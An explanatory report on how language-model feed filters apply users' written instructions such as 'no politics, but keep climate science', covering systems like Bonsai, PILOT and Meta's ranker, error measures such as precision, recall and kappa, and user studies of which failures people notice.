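# How reliably language models sort social media posts by users' written instructions

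## How a feed applies a written instruction, and what counts as an error

A social media feed is the list of posts that an app shows when someone opens it. There are far more posts than anyone could read, so software selects and orders them. Large platforms have mostly ordered posts by engagement, using a statistical model to predict which ones a person will like, answer or linger on, and showing the likeliest first. A newer kind of feed has a text box where the user describes what the feed should include and leave out. A large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text, which can follow instructions in ordinary words) then helps decide which posts fit. Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?* gives a typical request for funny posts about dogs, updates on the football club Arsenal, and nothing "distressing or political".

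Establishing whether those decisions are right is harder than it sounds, because one unwanted post can have several different causes, and the most familiar measure of correctness, the share of decisions that are right, can be very high for a filter that does nothing. The instruction "no politics, but keep climate science" shows both problems. Its first half is a topic exclusion, an instruction to keep posts about a named subject out of a feed. Its second half protects an overlapping subject, since many posts about climate science also concern governments.

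### From candidate posts to a finished feed

The system first gathers candidate posts to filter and rank. No system judges a whole network for each user. X (2026), describing the code behind its For You feed, lists two main sources: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers found by a similarity search. X first released that code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Research systems use smaller pools. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *PILOT*, built a feed-authoring tool for Bluesky, a network whose open interface lets outsiders supply feeds. The tool's later version capped the pool at 2,000 posts from at most five sources. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, drew every feed in their main experiment from one fixed set of 20,000 Bluesky posts. If the pool contains no posts about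 climate science, filtering and ranking can't add any to the feed.

Next the system judges each candidate post against the instruction and ranks the ones it keeps. In Bonsai, a research system that builds Bluesky feeds from plain-language requests, the model scores each post from 0 to 10. The system discards posts that score 0 and ranks the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, using weights the user sets (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, *BONSAI*, 2026).

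Judging and ranking can interfere with each other. Popowski and colleagues run two separate passes, one for broad relevance and one for quality, because a single prompt gave high scores to posts that broke a topic preference but met the user's other wishes. Under the example instruction, a funny and well-sourced post about a Senate vote could score high even though its topic should have ruled it out.

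Large platforms usually apply the written instruction late in the process. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a language model scores candidate posts supplied by the existing ranking software, along with some extra posts on newly stated interests. The system removes any post that scores below a threshold, then sorts the rest by a weighted average of the model's score for fit with the user's stated preferences and the older software's prediction of engagement.

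### What the model receives and returns

For each decision, the model receives a system prompt written by the developer, an instruction written by the user, and a post written by a stranger. The system prompt surrounds the other two and sets out how to treat them.

The system prompt can settle cases that the user's instruction doesn't cover. Bonsai's system prompt instructs the model to exclude a post if it relates to a "never show" topic "at all", but also to consider the post's main topic and to let neutral material through liberally. All of these instructions apply when someone types "no politics" into Bonsai. Another product could produce a different feed from the same two words without either model making a mistake.

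Systems also differ in what information about a post they give the model. Bonsai passes on the post's text and images. In Goyal and colleagues' tool, a small model reads at most 600 characters of a post and attaches up to five topic tags, which later steps match against the user's topics. Meta's scoring model receives descriptions in words, such as topic labels and details of the creator, which software has translated back from the ranking system's numerical codes.

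The model returns a label or a score. Bonsai's model returns "no", or "yes" with a priority from 1 to 10, and the quality pass of Popowski and colleagues returns a number between 0 and 1. Models do not always return what was requested. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared models on Bluesky posts and asked for a bare yes or no. Some answers contained extra text, some exceeded a limit of 10,000 tokens (word fragments), and in some cases the provider's safety filter blocked the request. The researchers counted the blocked cases as "yes". *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) reported similar errors and counted them as "no". Both choices are defensible for their purposes, but a feed also has to decide how to count each failed request, and that decision determines whether the user sees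 the post.

Older controls don't include this reading step. Keyword muting removes posts that contain a listed word, and X's feed does this before it scores anything. But political posts rarely contain the word "politics". In the study by Goyal and colleagues, one participant who wanted less political content could find no keywords that captured it and settled for lowering the priority of particular authors. Another excluded a dietary term by keyword and emptied the feed, because the rule also removed useful posts that merely mentioned the word.

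Keywords are sometimes more precise than language models, though. Carpenter and colleagues compared six lists of drug terms with four language models on 4,062 labelled tweets, of which 2.8% concerned opioids. The lists found between 5% and 39% of the opioid tweets, and the models found between 69% and 97%. But four of the six lists were more precise than every model, meaning that a larger share of the tweets they flagged concerned opioids. An unambiguous drug term is good evidence when it appears, but many tweets about opioids don't contain one.

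Embeddings are a middle option between matching keywords and reading a post in full. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, which lets software find similar texts with little computation. X uses embeddings to fetch posts from accounts the user does not follow. Goyal and colleagues use them to match a user's topic to a post's tags, so that "elections" can match "voting". However, a post can be similar to an instruction without satisfying it, because an embedding of "no politics" tends to be close to one of "politics".

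### Removing a post or moving it down

A hard exclusion removes every matching post, regardless of its other merits, while a soft preference only moves posts up or down the feed. People seem to find this distinction natural. Participants in the first study by Goyal and colleagues treated filters as hard constraints and numerical weights as matters of degree without being told to. The language model in the later version also translates "no X" into an exclusion and "less X" into a negative weight.

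A soft preference can have a weak effect in that tool. A post's priority is −g·ln(2 + age in hours) plus the sum of any weights it matches, where g sets how much freshness counts. With the middle setting, g = 1.8, and a weight of −2 on politics, a one-hour-old political post has the same priority as an unweighted post about seven hours old. The political post stays in the feed and may be near the top when there are few new posts.

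Other systems do not clearly separate ranking a post lower from removing it. Bonsai's published design gives "show less often" posts a score of 1 or 2, which keeps them in the feed at a low rank, but its system prompt instructs the model to filter them out unless they are particularly relevant or good. Meta's system gives posts on disliked topics negative scores and removes anything below a threshold, so a request for "less politics" could remove political posts entirely if the threshold is high enough.

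"But keep climate science" fits neither category well, since it is an exception to an exclusion. The tool built by Goyal and colleagues has no rule for that. It applies exclusions first, so a post that matches "politics" is removed before any rule about climate science could keep it. Turning the second half into an inclusion filter would be worse, because it would keep only matching posts and remove posts about dogs from the user's feed too. A model that compares each post with the whole sentence can at least represent the exception, though it may not apply it as the user meant.

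### Four hard posts

Suppose a runner writes four sentences about a marathon and complains in one of them that a campaign rally closed the road. This is a passing mention, a reference to a topic in a post that is mainly about something else. Most people who write "no politics" would probably keep the post, because they mean posts that are mainly about politics. Bonsai's prompt is ambiguous here, because "at all" suggests that any mention counts, while its reference to the main topic suggests that a passing mention doesn't.

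Models do get this wrong. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used a small model, Gemma 2 9B, to pick out posts about immigration. It flagged a post on Canadian elections that mentioned the author's immigrant background only in passing. It also misread a post about photographing the annual migration of birds as being about immigration. Better models should make fewer misreadings like this. But a model could understand every word of the runner's post and still not know which rule the user wanted.

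A joke that the Senate emits enough hot air to count as a greenhouse gas is about politicians and borrows a term from climate science, but contains no science. A user who is tired of arguments may enjoy it, while one who wants an hour without thinking about the Senate will not. Carpenter and colleagues found a similar case in a tweet alluding to a song named after a codeine drink. Two of their four models labeled it opioid-related, two did not, and the researchers themselves thought the right answer was unclear.

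A news report on a climate bill falls under both the exclusion and the exception in the six-word instruction, and the wording doesn't make clear which takes precedence. The user might want climate science without the legislation, in which case the exclusion applies, or climate coverage even when it involves a parliament, in which case the exception does.

The last case is a photograph posted without a caption, such as a chart of rising temperatures or a placard at a march. If the system passes on only text, the model has nothing to judge. If it also passes on images, the model may be able to judge the post, but it has to read the placard first.

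### Where a failure starts

These posts go wrong for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Sometimes the user left a preference out of the instruction. Popowski and colleagues use the term "articulation gap" for the difference between what a user wants from a feed and what the user manages to write down. They attribute it to people's difficulty in foreseeing the choices and edge cases that will come up. The climate bill is an example. A stronger model can guess better at what the user meant, but only the user can supply the missing preference.

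Sometimes the model misjudged a post even though the instruction was clear enough and the model had what it needed. The migrating birds are an unambiguous example.

In other cases, the system lacked the data or posts it needed. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had models judge Bluesky posts without the surrounding replies, linked pages or other platform data. Many posts are impossible to understand that way. "He should resign" may refer to a minister or a football manager, and a reader needs the post above to tell which. Technical faults have the same effect. When the tagging step fails in the tool of Goyal and colleagues, the post goes forward with no inferred tags, so a topic exclusion that relies on them cannot catch it.

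A rough way to tell these apart is to give a careful stranger the instruction and the same data the model had. If the stranger sorts the post correctly, the model misjudged it. If the stranger asks to see the picture or the thread, the data were missing. If the stranger asks what the user meant by "politics", the instruction was unclear. The test is rough because careful strangers disagree, and because a post can be missorted for more than one reason.

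### Counting the errors

Whatever its cause, a failure results in either a missed exclusion, where the feed shows a post the user asked not to see, or a wrongful removal, where the filter hides a post the user would have wanted. Recall is the share of posts that should be removed that the filter does remove, so missed exclusions lower it. Precision is the share of removed posts that should have been removed, so wrongful removals lower it.

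In an invented example, a feed has gathered 1,000 candidate posts, 100 of them political, and the user would want all the others. The filter correctly hides 90 of the political posts (90%) and wrongly hides 45 of the 900 others (5%). Of the 135 hidden posts, 90 are political, so precision is 67%. The user sees the remaining 865 posts, of which 10 are political, or about 1 in 87.

The next example uses the same filter and changes only the base rate, the share of all candidates that match the exclusion, from 10% to 2%.

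| | 100 political posts in 1,000 | 20 political posts in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts removed | 90 | 18 |
| Missed exclusions | 10 | 2 |
| Wrongful removals | 45 | 49 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 67% | 27% |
| Political posts among those shown | about 1 in 87 | about 1 in 467 |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| The same share if the filter removed nothing | 90% | 98% |

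Nearly three quarters of the posts the filter hides are now ones the user wanted. In general, precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)), where r is recall, b is the base rate and f is the share of wanted posts that the filter wrongly hides. When b is small, the f(1 − b) term dominates the denominator. To get back to 67% precision at the lower base rate, the filter would have to reduce f from 5% to under 1%.

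The same effect appears in real data. Carpenter and colleagues tested models on tweets containing "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand, and "smack", which can mean heroin or a blow. About 6.7% of the "fenty" tweets and 0.5% of the "smack" tweets concerned opioids. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 27 of the 28 relevant "smack" tweets and wrongly flagged 45 others, fewer than 1 in 100 of the irrelevant ones. That false alarm rate was slightly lower than on "fenty", but the model's precision fell from 86% on "fenty" to 38% on "smack" because relevant tweets were much rarer.

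The last two rows of the table show why accuracy alone can mislead. With 20 political posts, a filter that removes nothing is right more often than one that catches 90% of them. On 1,029 human-labelled examples, Meta's scoring model, described by Xu and colleagues, judged correctly whether an item matched the user's stated preferences 95.8% of the time, with precision of 75.6% and recall of 74.7%. Those figures are consistent with a test set containing about 87 matching items, in which case a model that never found a match would have been right roughly 92% of the time.

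Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance. It is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed share of agreement between two judges and c is the share expected if each judge assigned the same mix of labels at random. Complete agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In the invented example, kappa between filter and user is 0.74 with 100 political posts and 0.40 with 20, although accuracy is almost the same in both cases.

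Kappa can also show how consistent the reference labels are. Two of the researchers in the opioid study independently labelled 2,000 tweets and reached a kappa of 0.56 with "unsure" as an option, or 0.69 when "unsure" counted as "no". We can hardly expect a model to agree with such labels more than the labellers agreed with each other. In one case all four models contradicted the human label, and when the researchers looked again, they concluded that the models were probably right. For a personal feed, the natural reference is a set of personal labels, which are keep-or-remove judgements by the person whose instruction is being tested. If a stranger labels the posts instead, a disagreement with the model may be the model's error or the stranger's wrong guess about what the user meant.

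### Which errors users notice, and how many they can accept

A missed exclusion turns up on the screen. A wrongful removal leaves no trace unless the user goes looking for it. People discover filtering mistakes while browsing, as *Promptimizer* (2025) notes, and browsing shows only what got through. In the example, someone who reads 100 posts a day meets a political one about once a day, and loses about five wanted posts a day without knowing it. (This assumes that the missed posts are spread evenly. If they attract a lot of engagement and the ranking rewards it, they will sit nearer the top.)

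So complaints are a biased sample of the errors, and a developer who tunes a filter on complaints alone will tend to make it remove too much. Goyal and colleagues guard against this by requiring a post to match an exclusion more closely than an inclusion, because an over-broad exclusion "silently removes content". The fullest version of their tool also marks hidden posts and reports how much each rule hides.

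The purpose of a filter determines how many errors of each kind are tolerable. Carpenter and colleagues prefer recall to precision because a person can check the flagged tweets afterwards. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* also treats false alarms as the lesser problem, because a later step in the analysis probably discards most of them. A feed that hides posts usually has no later step to restore them, so a model that works well for either project could filter a feed poorly.

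Users also differ in what they want from a filter. One participant in the study by Goyal and colleagues avoided filters altogether because they feared missing something. Another wanted one topic removed entirely and another only reduced. The example filter hides one wanted post for every two political ones when there are 100 political posts among the candidates, but almost three wanted posts for every political one when there are 20. In the second case, someone who finds politics mildly tiresome would do well to switch the filter off. Someone whose day can be spoiled by a single political post might accept losing those wanted posts, but the filter would still let two political posts through.

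## What users ask for and which failures they expect

When people can write instructions for a feed, most of what they write is messier than "No politics, but keep climate science." El Malki and colleagues collected real instructions in the summer of 2025 during a field study of Bonsai, a tool for building feeds. Fifteen Bluesky users built feeds with it and read them for a median of 11 days. The researchers interviewed each person at the start and end of the study and logged how they used the tool. All but one of the participants were academics, and five already used custom feeds, so they were probably better than most people at describing what they wanted.

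Bonsai first uses a language model (GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024) to turn the user's description into a set of suggested sources and two lists of short preferences, headed "include posts about" and "limit posts about". The user can edit all of these, and marks each limit as "never show" or "show less often". The filter therefore applies some wording that the model wrote and the user approved. In the researchers' illustration of a feed about pets, one limit is "sad or distressing animal content". A user who wanted to avoid all distressing content would have to notice that this entry covers only animals and edit it.

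### What people wrote

The participants built 36 feeds between them. El Malki and colleagues counted how many of the instructions contained each kind of request.

| What the instruction contained | Feeds, of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred format or medium | 23 | links to research papers and to code |
| Two or more distinct topics | 20 | quantum computing, machine learning and European politics |
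| Criteria for sources | 16 | fewer posts from accounts with under 500 followers |
| Something to remove or reduce | 15 | "really political takes" |
| A language or place | 14 | posts in Spanish only |
| A standard of quality or engagement | 12 | trustworthy outlets, though "a bit of liberal bias is ok" |
| A time limit | 10 | posts from the last few hours |
| A link to people the user already follows | 6 | new accounts that those people follow |

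The counts add up to 116, so the average instruction combined about three of these features. A model that handles a single topic well could still do badly on an instruction that combines several features.

The simplest topic exclusion came from a participant who wanted "my chronological following timeline without any US mention". He was trying to avoid US-centred topics that didn't interest him. A model that followed his wording literally would also remove a British colleague's post about giving a talk in Boston, though keeping it would probably serve his purpose.

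Other exclusions mixed topics with tone and behaviour. One participant's list included news, politics, sad or rude posts, "discussions" and "quote-dunking" (quoting a post in order to mock it). Another wanted to avoid "outrage-farming content, repetitive posts, and really political takes". Deciding what is "really" political requires a judgement of degree. Repetition is even harder to judge, because Bonsai's model scores one post at a time and can't detect that the user has already read the same thing. Marianne Aubin Le Quéré, one of Bonsai's developers, told Princeton Engineering that keywords are a poor way to ask for posts that are funny or not depressing. Written instructions are better suited to such requests, but errors in following them are harder to establish, since two readers are more likely to agree on whether a post is about football than on whether it is depressing.

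Several participants wanted to keep following someone but stop seeing their posts on a particular subject. One enjoyed an academic's research posts but not their frequent posts about football, and found blocking football keywords too crude. Another had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky to avoid politics but still saw political posts, often from researchers whose work they wanted to follow. Unfollowing these people would also remove the posts participants wanted to see, so the filter has to work post by post.

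An older study, *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences* (Feng, Koo and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern on other networks. In early 2023, 24 users of Instagram, Mastodon, TikTok and Twitter each brought ten posts from their own feed, arranged them in the order they would have preferred, set aside any they would remove, and gave reasons. The study didn't involve a language model, but the 411 reasons show what a written instruction would have to convey. One Instagram user wanted no more pictures like a particular offensive one, but wanted to keep seeing posts from the person who had posted it. A TikTok user had no interest in the Grammy Awards but wanted posts about them anyway, to stay up to date. If that user had typed "I'm not interested in the Grammys", a model could reasonably have removed posts the user would have kept.

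Seventeen of the 24 gave more weight to the account behind a post than to its content, so people who exclude a topic may want an exemption that they don't think to write. Someone who asks for no sport might still want to know that a close friend has finished a first marathon.

Some exclusions were also temporary. One Mastodon user normally didn't mind professional posts but had recently been overwhelmed by those from senior people, and another suggested muting a category for a day. A written instruction usually stays in force until somebody edits it, so a model can be right to remove a post one week and wrong to remove a similar post the next.

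### Preferences that never reach the text box

Some people knew what they disliked but couldn't describe it. One Bonsai participant kept seeing posts that recommended a tool. The posts weren't advertisements, and the participant never found a definition that covered them. Another participant compared the problem to that of the US Supreme Court justice who could not define hard-core pornography but knew it when he saw it.

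Other participants could have written the exclusion but chose not to. One wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was "wrong" to write this down when people living through the conflict could not tune it out. Another felt uneasy about setting explicit rules for which news to see, though they accepted that ordinary feeds also create echo chambers. The articulation gap therefore comes partly from a lack of skill and partly from moral discomfort, and better prompting advice would help only with the lack of skill.

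People also leave things out of their instructions because they expect less of the tool than it can do. Popowski and colleagues note that users expect a feed builder to work like existing platforms, with topic and keyword search and little control over quality. Their system interviews users partly to identify unwanted topics that the current description would let in.

It follows that 15 feeds out of 36 is probably an undercount of how many had something their owner wanted gone.

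### What people expected to go wrong

When Bonsai's participants sat down to write, some of them doubted that the system would understand. Their doubts were of four kinds.

One participant, who had combined several subjects in one feed, was "not sure whether current language models are actually that good" at telling them apart, and also questioned whether the system could decide what was interesting. The concern about separating topics applies to more than half of the feeds, since 20 of the 36 covered two or more topics.

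The same participant felt "a bit uncomfortable giving too many instructions". This discomfort is sensible even if the model keeps track of every instruction, because each added preference can overlap with earlier ones and the user has to foresee the overlaps. For example, a user who asks for research news but no politics needs another rule to cover posts about a government cutting its research budget.

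Participants also worried that wording would matter in ways they couldn't predict. One assumed the description would be inserted into a longer prompt and began to wonder how best to phrase it. This made the description harder to write, although the attraction of the text box is that people can use their own words.

Finally, some participants doubted that the system would follow their instructions. One wanted the code to be public, to be sure that nobody was manipulating the instructions. Another was sceptical because they didn't know which model the system used or how it worked. Their experience with older controls gave people reason to be wary. One had repeatedly told Twitter to show less of something without effect, and another reported the same of Bluesky.

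These fears were strongest among people who knew the technology. One participant who worked with language models professionally described "a lot of hesitation in writing prompts" and wondered whether the system would work at all, but thought a general audience might not have the same difficulty. Experts may be better judges of the risk, or their fears may equally come from experience with weaker models. The study had far too few such people to tell which. In either case, a user who expects the model to fail may write a shorter and vaguer instruction than the model could have handled.

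Despite these fears, the participants who talked about filtering were mostly pleased with it. One said that Bonsai "eliminated junk" and was filtering perfectly. The participant with 30 muted keywords could now read researchers' work without seeing their politics, and was very happy with the "limit posts about" list. Even the participant who had doubted that models could separate topics found the feed "very accurate to what I described" and could trace most posts to something in the instruction.

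The users' praise is weak evidence that their fears were unfounded, because they couldn't see wrongful removals. One user asked for a view of how (say) 3,000 posts became 2,000, to understand what had been left out. The users' standard of comparison was also low. A filter that lets through a tenth of the political posts would seem excellent to someone whose keyword list had let through most of them.

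Six of the 15 participants found that their initial feed as a whole fell short of expectations, and they either stopped using it or built another. One had asked for local people and for accounts followed by people they already followed. Bonsai had no data on where accounts were and could not suggest accounts from existing connections. It supplied other posts anyway, and the participant found them overwhelming. None of the four doubts covers this case, because people worried about whether the model would understand them, and Bonsai could not have met this request however clearly it was written.

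### How PILOT's users lost their meaning

The two studies of PILOT by Goyal and colleagues give a closer view of the step between an intention and a rule. The first had seven participants, who spent about an hour building feeds from keywords and authors, with no language model. The second had ten, two of whom had also taken part in the first. In a single session they tried three versions of the tool:

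- a basic version with only preference buttons on each post;
- a middle version that added keyword and author filters, a visible list of rules, and a text box for written requests;
- a full version that added matching by topic, numerical weights, and explanations of why each post appeared or was hidden.

PILOT uses a language model differently from Bonsai. The model turns a written request into at most eight proposed rules, which take effect only if the user accepts them, and it tags posts by topic. A fixed procedure, not the model, scores and ranks the posts, and it always gives the same result for the same posts, rules, settings and time. The studies therefore show how much of a person's meaning the rules preserve, but they can't show how well a model judges a post directly against a written request.

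Seven of the ten participants in the second study ran into keywords that didn't capture what they meant. One wanted listings from an area of physics and realised that the filter would look for the words "quantum physics", which a paper in the field would rarely use. Another asked for academic papers, got a rule for the keyword "academic", and complained that the system "just rephrased what I wrote". The middle version relied mainly on matching words, and no single word picks out academic papers, so the language model was not necessarily to blame.

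The buttons caused a different kind of misunderstanding. Eight participants judged at least one post on something other than its topic, and seven had a case where the system found the right topic but took it too broadly or too narrowly. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. Others were reacting to a source they didn't find credible or to a particular publication. With a text box, a person can write "nothing in languages I can't read", so these counts of button presses don't show how often a model misreads a written request.

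Even when users write down their reasons, the system can apply them too broadly, a problem both kinds of control share. Six participants noticed that their feed had moved in the right direction but too far. One liked a handful of food posts and then saw little else. "No politics" can overshoot in the same way if the filter removes every post about schools, housing or the weather. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026), a set of proposals for redesigning platforms, suggests keeping a log of each user's written instructions, with "up" and "down" controls for when the algorithm overcorrects or undercorrects. Such controls could repair a rule that is too strong, but would do little for a rule based on the wrong reason, such as a dislike of art attributed to the person who couldn't read the posts.

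In the first study, participants usually planned their inclusions but created exclusions as soon as they saw an unwanted post. Exclusions written this way may fit the rest of the feed badly. For example, one participant who came across AI-generated content excluded the words "AI" and "GPT". That rule also hides posts the participant might have liked, such as news about AI and complaints about AI-generated content.

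### Why PILOT is stricter about exclusions

Goyal and colleagues expected that exclusions would sometimes filter out too much. In the full version of PILOT, a rule can match by topic instead of by word. If the user's term is identical to one of a post's tags, the rule applies. Otherwise, the software compares the term's embedding with the tags' embeddings. To count as a match, the cosine similarity (a measure of closeness with a maximum of 1) must reach a fixed minimum. It must also be well above the term's average similarity to the other tags in the pool, measured in standard deviations (a z-score).

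| Type of rule | Minimum similarity | Minimum z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Include, promote or demote | 0.45 | 2.75 |
| Exclude | 0.50 | 3.25 |

For example, if the tags in a pool have an average similarity of 0.15 to "politics", with a standard deviation of 0.12, a tag with a similarity of 0.51 is three standard deviations above the average. That tag would match a rule for "less politics" but not one for "no politics".

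The stricter thresholds are meant to limit silent removals, but they also let through more posts that users wanted excluded. If a user who still sees too much politics replaces "less politics" with "no politics", some borderline posts would even move up the feed, because the old rule pushed them down and the new one doesn't match them. The paper gives no precision or recall for either setting, so it is unclear how many posts this affects.

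PILOT compares only the letters in terms of fewer than four characters, because abbreviations produced unreliable similarities when the researchers were calibrating the system. This affects some terms that users would naturally exclude, such as "AI" and "US". Keyword rules are no safer for these terms because they ignore capitalization. If the participant who wanted a timeline without the US had typed "US" as a keyword in PILOT, the filter would have removed every post containing the word "us".

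### Obedience as users see it

In the second PILOT study, ten participants rated whether they trusted the tool to interpret their requests correctly. Eight agreed for the basic version, six for the middle version and nine for the full version. The middle version had a text box and a list of rules but didn't show what the rules were doing. The differences may be due to chance or the order of testing, since there were only ten participants and they always tested the basic version first. Still, the differences fit what participants said. One participant discovered that a filter matched no posts, and said that without this information they would have kept adding filters.

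Users are sometimes wrong when they report that the system disobeyed them. One participant meant to press "rarely show" on a post but pressed it on the neighbouring post by mistake, and was annoyed when the unwanted post came back. They said they would put up with this about twice more before giving up. PILOT had followed the instruction it received, but to the user the result looked the same as if it had failed to exclude the post.

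Wrongful removals are even harder to learn about by asking users. The survey in the PILOT study asked participants whether they agreed that the feed had filtered out things they wanted to see. Some answered the question as written, but others agreed and then described content that was working well. Goyal and colleagues excluded the answers to this item from their comparisons, which removed the survey's only direct evidence on wrongful removals.

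### What larger groups do

Larger studies from 2026 measure what users do rather than what they expect. Xu and colleagues tested Meta's system for several months on adult users in the United States and Canada. When someone gave feedback on a post, the app offered fixed reasons such as "spam" alongside reasons that a model had written for that post. Users chose the model's reasons 76% of the time, although both kinds appeared equally often and looked alike. So people seem to want to give specific feedback, at least when they can pick it from a list. They could not write their own reasons in the test, and the researchers accept that only a limited share of users will volunteer any feedback. Their paper illustrates mixed requests, such as more technology news without the hype about AI, but doesn't show how common such requests are.

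*Dear Algo* (2026) examines a feature of Meta's Threads that accepts written requests. People can post a request publicly, adopt someone else's by reposting it, or add one privately. The researchers compared each person's use of the home feed in the week before a request with the week after. They analyzed the three groups separately because people may have different motives for each kind of request. That seems wise given the Bonsai interviews, since someone who feels bad about privately asking for less news about a war is unlikely to ask for it publicly.

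Logs can also mislead a platform that counts edits as complaints, because people who leave an instruction alone aren't necessarily content with it. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a 10-day study in which 15 people stated what they wanted to see more of or avoid on YouTube Shorts. One group received prompts to reconsider while they watched, and made an average of 11.5 refinements each. The other group had to make refinements on their own initiative and averaged only 0.14, even though just 20% of the videos in their feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 49% in the prompted group. Some of them forgot that the tool was there.

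Interviews and logs of this kind cannot show how often the errors users worry about actually happen. Calculating an error rate requires counting correct decisions as well as wrong ones, and a participant who remembers one stray political post may have read fifty other posts or five thousand. El Malki and colleagues had seven annotators compare posts with written preferences, but the preferences were other people's. To measure the errors, users themselves would have to label a sample of posts that includes the hidden ones.

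## Tests against users' own labels

The most direct way to test a personal filter is to have its owner mark a set of posts "keep" or "remove", run the filter on the same posts and count the disagreements. The count includes both posts the filter wrongly removed and those it wrongly kept, and nobody else has to guess what the owner meant.

These personal labels record what a person wants, whether or not the instruction conveys it. If someone forgets to write down an exception and the model follows the instruction as written, the result still counts as an error. The measured errors therefore reflect both the model's misjudgements and gaps in users' instructions. This makes models harder to compare, but the results are close to what a user of a feed experiences.

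### Three ways to build the same filter

The most thorough test of this kind comes from Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*. Their 37 participants, most of them undergraduates and none of them programmers, imagined that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each person first marked 100 real comments to keep or remove, following their own taste. They then built three filters in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

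- In the labelling condition, they marked further comments, and a small statistical classifier learned from the marks. It kept asking about the comments it was least sure of.
- In the rules condition, they listed words and phrases to remove and could add exceptions. The software suggested similar phrases and caught variant spellings.
- In the prompting condition, they described unwanted comments in ordinary words, with examples if they liked, and GPT-4 applied the descriptions. The version dated from November 2023.

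The researchers combine precision and recall into one score, F1, which is 2pr / (p + r), where p is precision and r is recall. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. For example, a filter with precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18.

The table shows how far prompting was ahead of or behind the other two methods at three points in the 15 minutes. Asterisks mark differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

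| Prompting compared with | After | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 5 minutes | +0.03 | +0.28* | +0.16* | +0.02 |
| Rules | 10 minutes | −0.02 | +0.27* | +0.13* | +0.01 |
| Rules | 15 minutes | −0.02 | +0.23* | +0.11* | 0.00 |
| Labelling | 5 minutes | +0.13* | +0.19* | +0.16* | +0.02 |
| Labelling | 10 minutes | +0.08 | +0.23* | +0.16* | +0.01 |
| Labelling | 15 minutes | +0.07 | +0.21* | +0.14* | 0.00 |

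Prompting caught many more of the unwanted comments but was no more accurate overall. Participants wanted 35 of their 100 comments removed on average, so a gain of 0.23 in recall means about eight more unwanted comments caught. For accuracy to stay the same, the filter must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. These figures are rough because they treat averages as if they belonged to one person.

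Participants disagreed about whether that trade-off was a good one. One worried about ending up in an echo chamber and wanted to know what "really crazy people" were saying, even if it was frustrating. Another thought a filter that removed too little was far worse than one that removed too much, since there would always be other posts to read.

Prompting was also quick. On average, prompted filters reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. People who wrote prompts looked at only 53 comments while building their filters, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labelling. This matters to someone who is building a filter to avoid reading such comments. Even so, participants did not rank any of the three methods significantly higher than the others for use in real life.

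Participants found rules the easiest method for avoiding a specific topic or event. One said that after a distressing event such as a bombing, they would just list the relevant words, whereas a prompt might also remove comments on similar subjects. Someone who wants to avoid a single trial or football match may therefore not need a language model, though "politics" is too broad for a short list of words.

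### Why the prompts stopped improving

The precision of the prompted filters rose slightly for two minutes, dipped and then levelled off. Their recall rose for longer before levelling off. The rules kept improving, narrowing the gap in F1 from 0.16 at five minutes to 0.11 at fifteen. They might have narrowed it further with more time.

Part of the explanation is that people tended to add new categories of unwanted comments, because making an existing category more specific took more thought. GPT-4 checked each category separately, and the filter removed a comment if any category matched. A new category could therefore raise recall by removing more comments, but it couldn't restore a comment that another category had removed. An exception applied only to its own category, so someone who wanted to avoid politics but keep climate science would have to repeat the exception in every category that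 might catch a post about the climate.

Wang and colleagues checked each category separately because, in pilot tests that put all of a user's categories into one request, GPT-4 sometimes skipped comments or whole categories. A feed with a single text box, where people put several topics into one instruction, may have the same problem, although the model tested is now three years old.

When participants did try to be more specific, the most common problem was that the model read their categories too broadly and confused degrees of severity. One person wanted to remove serious personal attacks but keep milder ones, such as calling someone a fool, and couldn't get the model to separate them. Another couldn't teach it to distinguish threats from comments that merely used the word "shoot" or "kill", which is a serious weakness in a discussion about guns. The instruction was partly to blame in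 the first case, because a careful stranger would also need to ask which attacks counted as serious. The second case looks more like a misjudgement by the model.

In other cases the model lacked information. One participant wanted to remove irrelevant comments, but the model was given only the comments and nothing about the video, so no rewording of the instruction could have fixed the problem. Another wanted to remove what they considered obvious disinformation about Portland, but the model's judgments of what was obvious differed from theirs.

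Some decisions baffled participants. One participant's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and the participant could only guess that the model had detected something harmful in it. Another participant pasted in a comment as an example of what to remove, but the filter still kept it. The system prompt may have contributed to this, because it instructed the model to flag a comment only if it "completely satisfied" the description. A comment that matched the example but only part of the description could therefore stay.

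Participants responded by making their prompts more like the other two methods. Some wrote lists of insults, hoping that the model would catch variants without generalising further. Others pasted in misclassified comments, and four people used more than five examples. One of them found that examples helped up to a point, but that many similar ones confused the model. Nobody tested different wordings of the same request, so the study can't show how much of the trouble came from phrasing.

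### Disagreement over the same comments

A better model would not have removed all the errors, because the participants wanted different things. For half of the comments, at most 75% of the people who judged the comment shared the majority view. Even an ideal single filter for everybody, which always matched the majority view, would contradict at least a quarter of the judgements on those comments, and so at least an eighth of all judgements.

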